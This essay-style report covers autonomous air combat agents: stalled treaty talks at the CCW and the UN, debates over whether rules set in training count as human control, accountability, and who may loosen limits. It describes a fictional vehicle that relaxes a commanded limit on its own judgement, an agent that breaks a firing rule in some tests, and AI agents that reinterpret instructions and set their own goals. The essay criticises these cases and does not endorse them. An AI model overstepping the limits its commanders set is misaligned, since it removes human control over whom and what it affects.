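The ICRC wanted to add a ban on weapons triggered by people or aimed at a profile that represents people, and a rule restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature. The paper gives examples such as tanks, missiles and warships. An agent that attacks enemy fighters could probably satisfy both rules because its target profile represents a military aircraft, even though the aircraft has a person inside. The second rule would exclude a chartered airliner carrying troops, which is a military target only while it has that use and might be carrying civilians by the time it is hit.

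Austria told the preparatory committee that the adopted report remained "quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted states to negotiate a protocol based on the report. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States considers existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a mandate that all could accept, but neither country's statement called for a treaty.

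The states disagree mainly about whether an outside rule should define human control, and less about whether they want it. Russia also called human control important for compliance.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. Midway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument in its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can veto a decision.

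Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was scaled back. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

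Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The decision keeps the talks going and does not rule out a binding protocol, but it creates no duty for anyone who builds or flies an air combat agent. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

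States could also negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and Spoljaric called on states to conclude one by 2026, and 152 states then voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3 and set up consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's committee on disarmament approved another by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had supported the first two, voted against it. The Assembly decides by majority, so neither the United States nor Russia could block it from starting treaty negotiations, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined.

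## Arguments: whether rules set in training amount to human control

The diplomats in Geneva did not settle what counts as human control. For an air combat agent, the dispute is whether people control a shot if they set the rules beforehand but nobody approves the shot itself.

### The case for judgement in advance

People already make many decisions about force before a fight. Commanders write rules of engagement in advance, and a pilot who fires a long-range missile chooses the target and then leaves the missile to steer itself. ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's policy, treats autonomous weapons the same way. It argues that people exercise control through software, so the real choice is between a human decision made "live" and one specified earlier for a machine to carry out.

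Armed forces also work like this with human subordinates. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the method. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines. They accept that mutual trust does not carry over, so the commander has to rely on training, testing and certification instead.

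An earlier work with the same title, Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), argues that practice can speed up trained reactions, but nobody can speed up careful deliberation. Devitt therefore proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises an autonomous system's behaviour for periods when nobody can intervene. Before signing, the commander would work through fast engagements in slowed-down simulations with lawyers, engineers and operators. The directive would list the authorised missions and conditions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, who is responsible for each function, and the records that the system must keep.

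Software may also follow a rule more consistently than people do. A frightened or exhausted pilot may break a rule they know well, but a software block on firing outside a set area works the same way on every mission. Schmitt (2013), a legal scholar who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that they might have better sensors or make better decisions in very dangerous places, in which case a ban would put civilians at greater risk. That is plausible, but none of the studies of air combat agents compares how often agents and pilots break the same rule.

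The case for treating rules set in training as human control is strongest for limits that people write directly. *Autonomous control is human control* assumes that human-written software determines the weapon's behaviour, but nobody writes a learned policy. A reader raised this problem under the post, and the published reply accepts that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn. A hard limit restricts the agent's own commands in this way. But if a pilot asks for 500 feet of separation and training only penalises the agent for coming closer, the pilot has influenced the agent without controlling its distance.

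### Situations unlike training

A learned rule may fail in conditions that training did not cover, and pilots may not recognise those conditions. Maj. Greg Search, the first U.S. Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, gives an example in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026). On the autonomy software's first live flight on one of these jets, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed within a mapped area. This is easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent made an inappropriate turn. Search stepped in and gave it a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

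He adds that an agent trained to support ground troops within a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting them in an area of another shape, even though the strike mission would seem the bigger change to a pilot.

Supporters of advance rules can reply that people should keep essential rules outside the learned policy and use the agent only in conditions that testers have covered. Search recommends comparing the inputs expected on the day of use with those in training. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard of control for all weapons. They think milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for others that operate in very limited settings. By that reasoning, an agent fighting over a closed stretch of sea would need less supervision than one patrolling near airline routes.

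This reply covers only the dangers designers anticipate. Devitt modelled her directive on advance care directives, in which patients decide about future medical treatment. She admits that ample evidence shows these often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change in ways the earlier conversations did not cover. She answers that people can confine an autonomous system to functions they can plan for.

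People also have to decide what a machine should do when a limit conflicts with the purpose of the mission. Hepworth and colleagues give a fictional example of an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back before accepting a detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour around it adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after learning of it.

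Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command, and for an ambulance it probably is. But a limit is only a preference if the machine may relax it when it judges that the mission requires doing so. If an agent could treat its list of permitted targets that way, the list would no longer control whom it attacks. Commanders would therefore need to specify in advance which limits an agent may relax and which it must keep even if the mission fails.

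### Weighing civilian harm

Schmitt is responding to Human Rights Watch, which argues that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement involved. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise describes such decisions as value judgements about a particular attack, and says people must make them.

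Schmitt separates the two sides of the calculation, civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces already estimate civilian harm with a formal method that considers factors such as a weapon's precision and blast, and he thinks software could do this about as reliably. He doubts that machines will soon assess military advantage well, because it changes during a war. Destroying a command post is worth more early on than when the enemy is close to defeat, even if the attacker expects five civilian deaths in both cases.

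He proposes that people set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target. Software could adjust the limit for circumstances that people had specified, such as whether a tank is heading towards the front, and operators could change it as the war developed.

An air force might, for example, forbid an agent to shoot over built-up areas unless the target is a bomber approaching a city. A hard limit could enforce this if the agent could identify the bomber reliably. But the agent would need a working data link to learn of a ceasefire that began five minutes ago. Without a link, the rules would have to be so cautious that the agent would pass up many lawful shots. Schmitt's answer is workable where an air force accepts missing those shots, but weak where the agent must attack near civilians without communications.

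Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose using autonomous weapons without human control during the engagement, even assuming that the weapons could obey the law better than people. Better rules would therefore not remove their objection. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, George Orwell chose not to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks every lawful target removes the possibility of such restraint.

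Designers could build some restraint into an agent, for instance by forbidding it to attack damaged aircraft that are flying home. That would save some lives, but Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's freedom to refuse for reasons that nobody foresaw. They also acknowledge the counterargument that soldiers' anger and cruelty can lead to unlawful killing. In air combat, their objection is strongest at close range, where a pilot may see that an opponent has stopped fighting. Beyond visual range, the pilot sees a symbol on a display, which is unlikely to prompt mercy.

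Some supporters of human control do not want a ban on autonomous weapons. In the Air University paper *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook concludes that these weapons do not inherently violate the laws of war, but recommends adding a requirement of "meaningful human control".

### Too little time to intervene

Devitt quotes Peter Asaro, who argued for a ban in 2012, as saying that people who decide on lethal force need "sufficient time" to deliberate. Supervision in flight may not provide that time. Search describes a fighter pilot who is flying at full speed to intercept an enemy and may be able to send an accompanying agent only one command every five minutes. At 500 knots, the agent's aircraft would cover about 42 nautical miles between commands. Even if pilots could respond at once, the experiments on supervision have not shown that they would notice a serious breach in time.

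Devitt sees this as a reason to deliberate beforehand. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, suggests in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) that agents could also give pilots more time. Uncrewed wingmen flying ahead could draw enemy fire, leaving the pilot free to check a target instead of dodging missiles. But the legal duty to take precautions depends on what is feasible, so a pilot with more time and information has fewer excuses for a mistake.

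Earlier judgement can also be too remote from the outcome to count as control. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement should be a key part of the explanation for what happened, such as why a weapon hit one target and not another. She thinks agents built on large language models to combine battlefield intelligence fail this test because they reinterpret their instructions and set their own intermediate goals.

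A flight policy that stops learning before the mission is a simpler case, and whether it passes Davidovic's test depends on its task. When the pilot designates the target, that choice explains which aircraft the agent attacked, but after an order to clear an area, the policy explains it. By this test, people can therefore leave the manoeuvring to a fast agent more safely than the choice of target. Search makes the same distinction, expecting that an agent could one day fly a whole mission "except for target selection and weapon employment".

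If a supervisor is supposed to be able to stop an attack, testers should measure whether the supervisor can. Khachatryan wants a guaranteed maximum delay for override commands, even under jamming. He also wants tests that make the system misidentify a target, to find out whether the operator notices.

### Who is responsible for a wrong shot

At least three people may have shaped an unlawful attack: the pilot who specified the behaviour, the developer who built it in and the commander who sent the agent. Philosophers have worried that none of them would be fully responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) traces this "responsibility gap" to Matthias, who argued that nobody can answer for a learning machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, and to Sparrow, who extended the argument to autonomous weapons. The paper also proves that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions,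 but the proof applies to an air force only if those conditions hold there.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. This is a good reason to hold commanders responsible for using a weapon they know to be unreliable. The argument is less convincing when someone misinformed them about the risk.

Suppose a pilot advising the developer asks for an agent that never fires until two sensors agree on the target's identity. The developer implements this as a penalty, which discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, and in tests the agent breaks the rule in 2% of engagements. The developer leaves this figure out of the commander's summary and writes that the agent "includes the two-sensor rule". The commander could ask how often the agent breaks the rule but doesn't, and activates it. The agent then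 shoots down a friendly aircraft. Although the pilot asked for the right behaviour, all three people contributed to the result, and each can blame someone else.

Devitt's directive is meant to prevent this by separating the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. She argues that commanders are morally responsible only if they had a free choice, adequate knowledge and the ability to act. She also warns of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they no longer understand or control. A supervising pilot who can send one command every five minutes could easily end up in that position.

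According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), the delay between authorisation and attack also lets a commander deny knowing what the system would do. A signed directive would make that denial harder. The state remains responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, but that does not establish any individual's guilt. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which the state would be liable for the harm without anyone having to prove a crime. According to Schmitt, an operator who launches an autonomous weapon where it is likely to cause excessive civilian harm has broken the law, even though the weapon selects the target.

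### If the other side drops the limit

An air force may want to keep a limit but fear that its opponents will not. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will add more autonomy until people can no longer supervise it effectively.

Similar pressure could gradually weaken the limits on air combat agents. Suppose two air forces, A and B, each decide whether their agents must confirm a target with a second sensor before firing. The check takes time, so an agent without it often shoots first. The table gives invented payoffs for A, and B's are the mirror image.

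| A's choice | B's choice | No further costs | Any side that drops the check loses 1.5 | A side loses 1.5 only if it alone drops the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Drop | Keep | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Keep | Drop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop | Drop | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

If dropping the check has no further drawbacks, A gains a point by dropping it whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both drop it and end up with 2 points each instead of 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

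An agent that fires on the evidence of one sensor will sometimes hit its own side, and these losses can reverse the choice to drop the check. If they exceed one point, keeping the check is better whatever the opponent does. In the table they are 1.5 points, so neither side needs a treaty to restrain it. Keeping a limit is likewise better when it keeps an agent out of conditions in which it often fails.

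The loss of trust after an accident may do more harm than the accident itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were in the loop both times. Scharre writes that after the second, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that dropping a limit makes an agent 10% more effective but creates a 1% chance each day of an accident that grounds it for the rest of a 30-day campaign. If the agent with the limit achieves one unit a day and never causes such an accident, it achieves 30. The agent without it can expect

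$$1.1 \times \sum_{k=0}^{29} 0.99^{k} \approx 28.6$$

so even this small daily risk outweighs the advantage.

Agreements between states are more fragile. The last column of the table represents an agreement that punishes a side, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of allies, only if it drops the check while the other keeps it. Each side then does best by copying the other, so they may both keep the check or both drop it. Such an agreement lasts only while each side believes the other complies, and inspectors would find it hard to verify a limit that engineers can change overnight. Unlike such an agreement, the basic duty not to attack civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it.

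Existing agreements may also leave out uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel, flew in front of an uncrewed US aircraft over the Black Sea and struck it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) argues that this would have violated the US–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

The temptation is stronger the more the limit reduces performance. The reduction was small for the best strike plans but could have been large for the AlphaDogfight winner, which used head-on gun attacks.

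Some arguments for more autonomy do not require looser limits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that after an American F-15E was shot down over Iran in April 2026, 155 aircraft took part in the operation to rescue its crew of two. This is a strong reason to take people out of the cockpit. With nobody aboard, waiting for a second sensor puts only a machine at risk, so an air force may find it easier to keep that check.

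### Who may change a limit, and how fast

Limits also have to change during operations. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot would adjust the route, but an agent might start cutting the corner to cover more ground. He writes that the only remedies under current guidance are a change at Air Force level or an amendment to the aircraft's manual.

Search calls for a single "agent manual" for supervising agents on every type of aircraft. The U.S. Air Force already has manuals of this kind for flight testing and medical evacuation. The new one would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, rating a task as harder when the operator can't send commands as often as the agent needs them. It would also express the risks as probabilities and set out operators' responsibilities as conditions change. Search also wants to change operators' tendency to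 treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, because much of an agent's value lies in finding solutions that they did not think of.

A shared manual would help units learn from one another, but its probabilities would apply only to a particular agent and software version. Each agent would therefore need its own supplement, with new figures after every significant update. The U.S. Air Force wants to rapidly deploy the best algorithms from competing suppliers, so these supplements could soon be out of date.

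Operators also need to know which unexpected actions they may accept. They can judge an unexpected turn inside the permitted area on its merits, but they should not have to decide whether a shot at a forbidden target is acceptable.

Search would give combat aircrew the final say on how to classify an agent's tasks. That leaves open who may loosen a limit that protects other people. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines whether pilots or command centres should direct uncrewed aircraft. One workable division would let any supervisor tighten a limit immediately but let only the authority that set it loosen it.

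| Limit | Who could loosen it | Reasonable speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stress on the aircraft | The engineering authority, after tests | Weeks or longer |
| Separation in practice combat | The command that may waive the rule for pilots | Days, with an expiry date |
| Permitted targets, area and time | A commander with delegated authority | Minutes, over a secure link |
| Standard formation or tactic | The flight lead | Seconds |

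If the link failed, the agent would keep the last limits it had received, and any temporary permission would still expire on time. Unlike the ambulance in the fictional example, the agent could not grant itself an exception.

Investigators would need a record of all this. Khachatryan proposes tamper-evident logs of the software version and settings, the sensor data the pilot received, the time of each warning, and every human override. For each changed limit, the logs should also include the old and new values, the reason, and who approved it. They should include the same details for changes to the reward's penalties.
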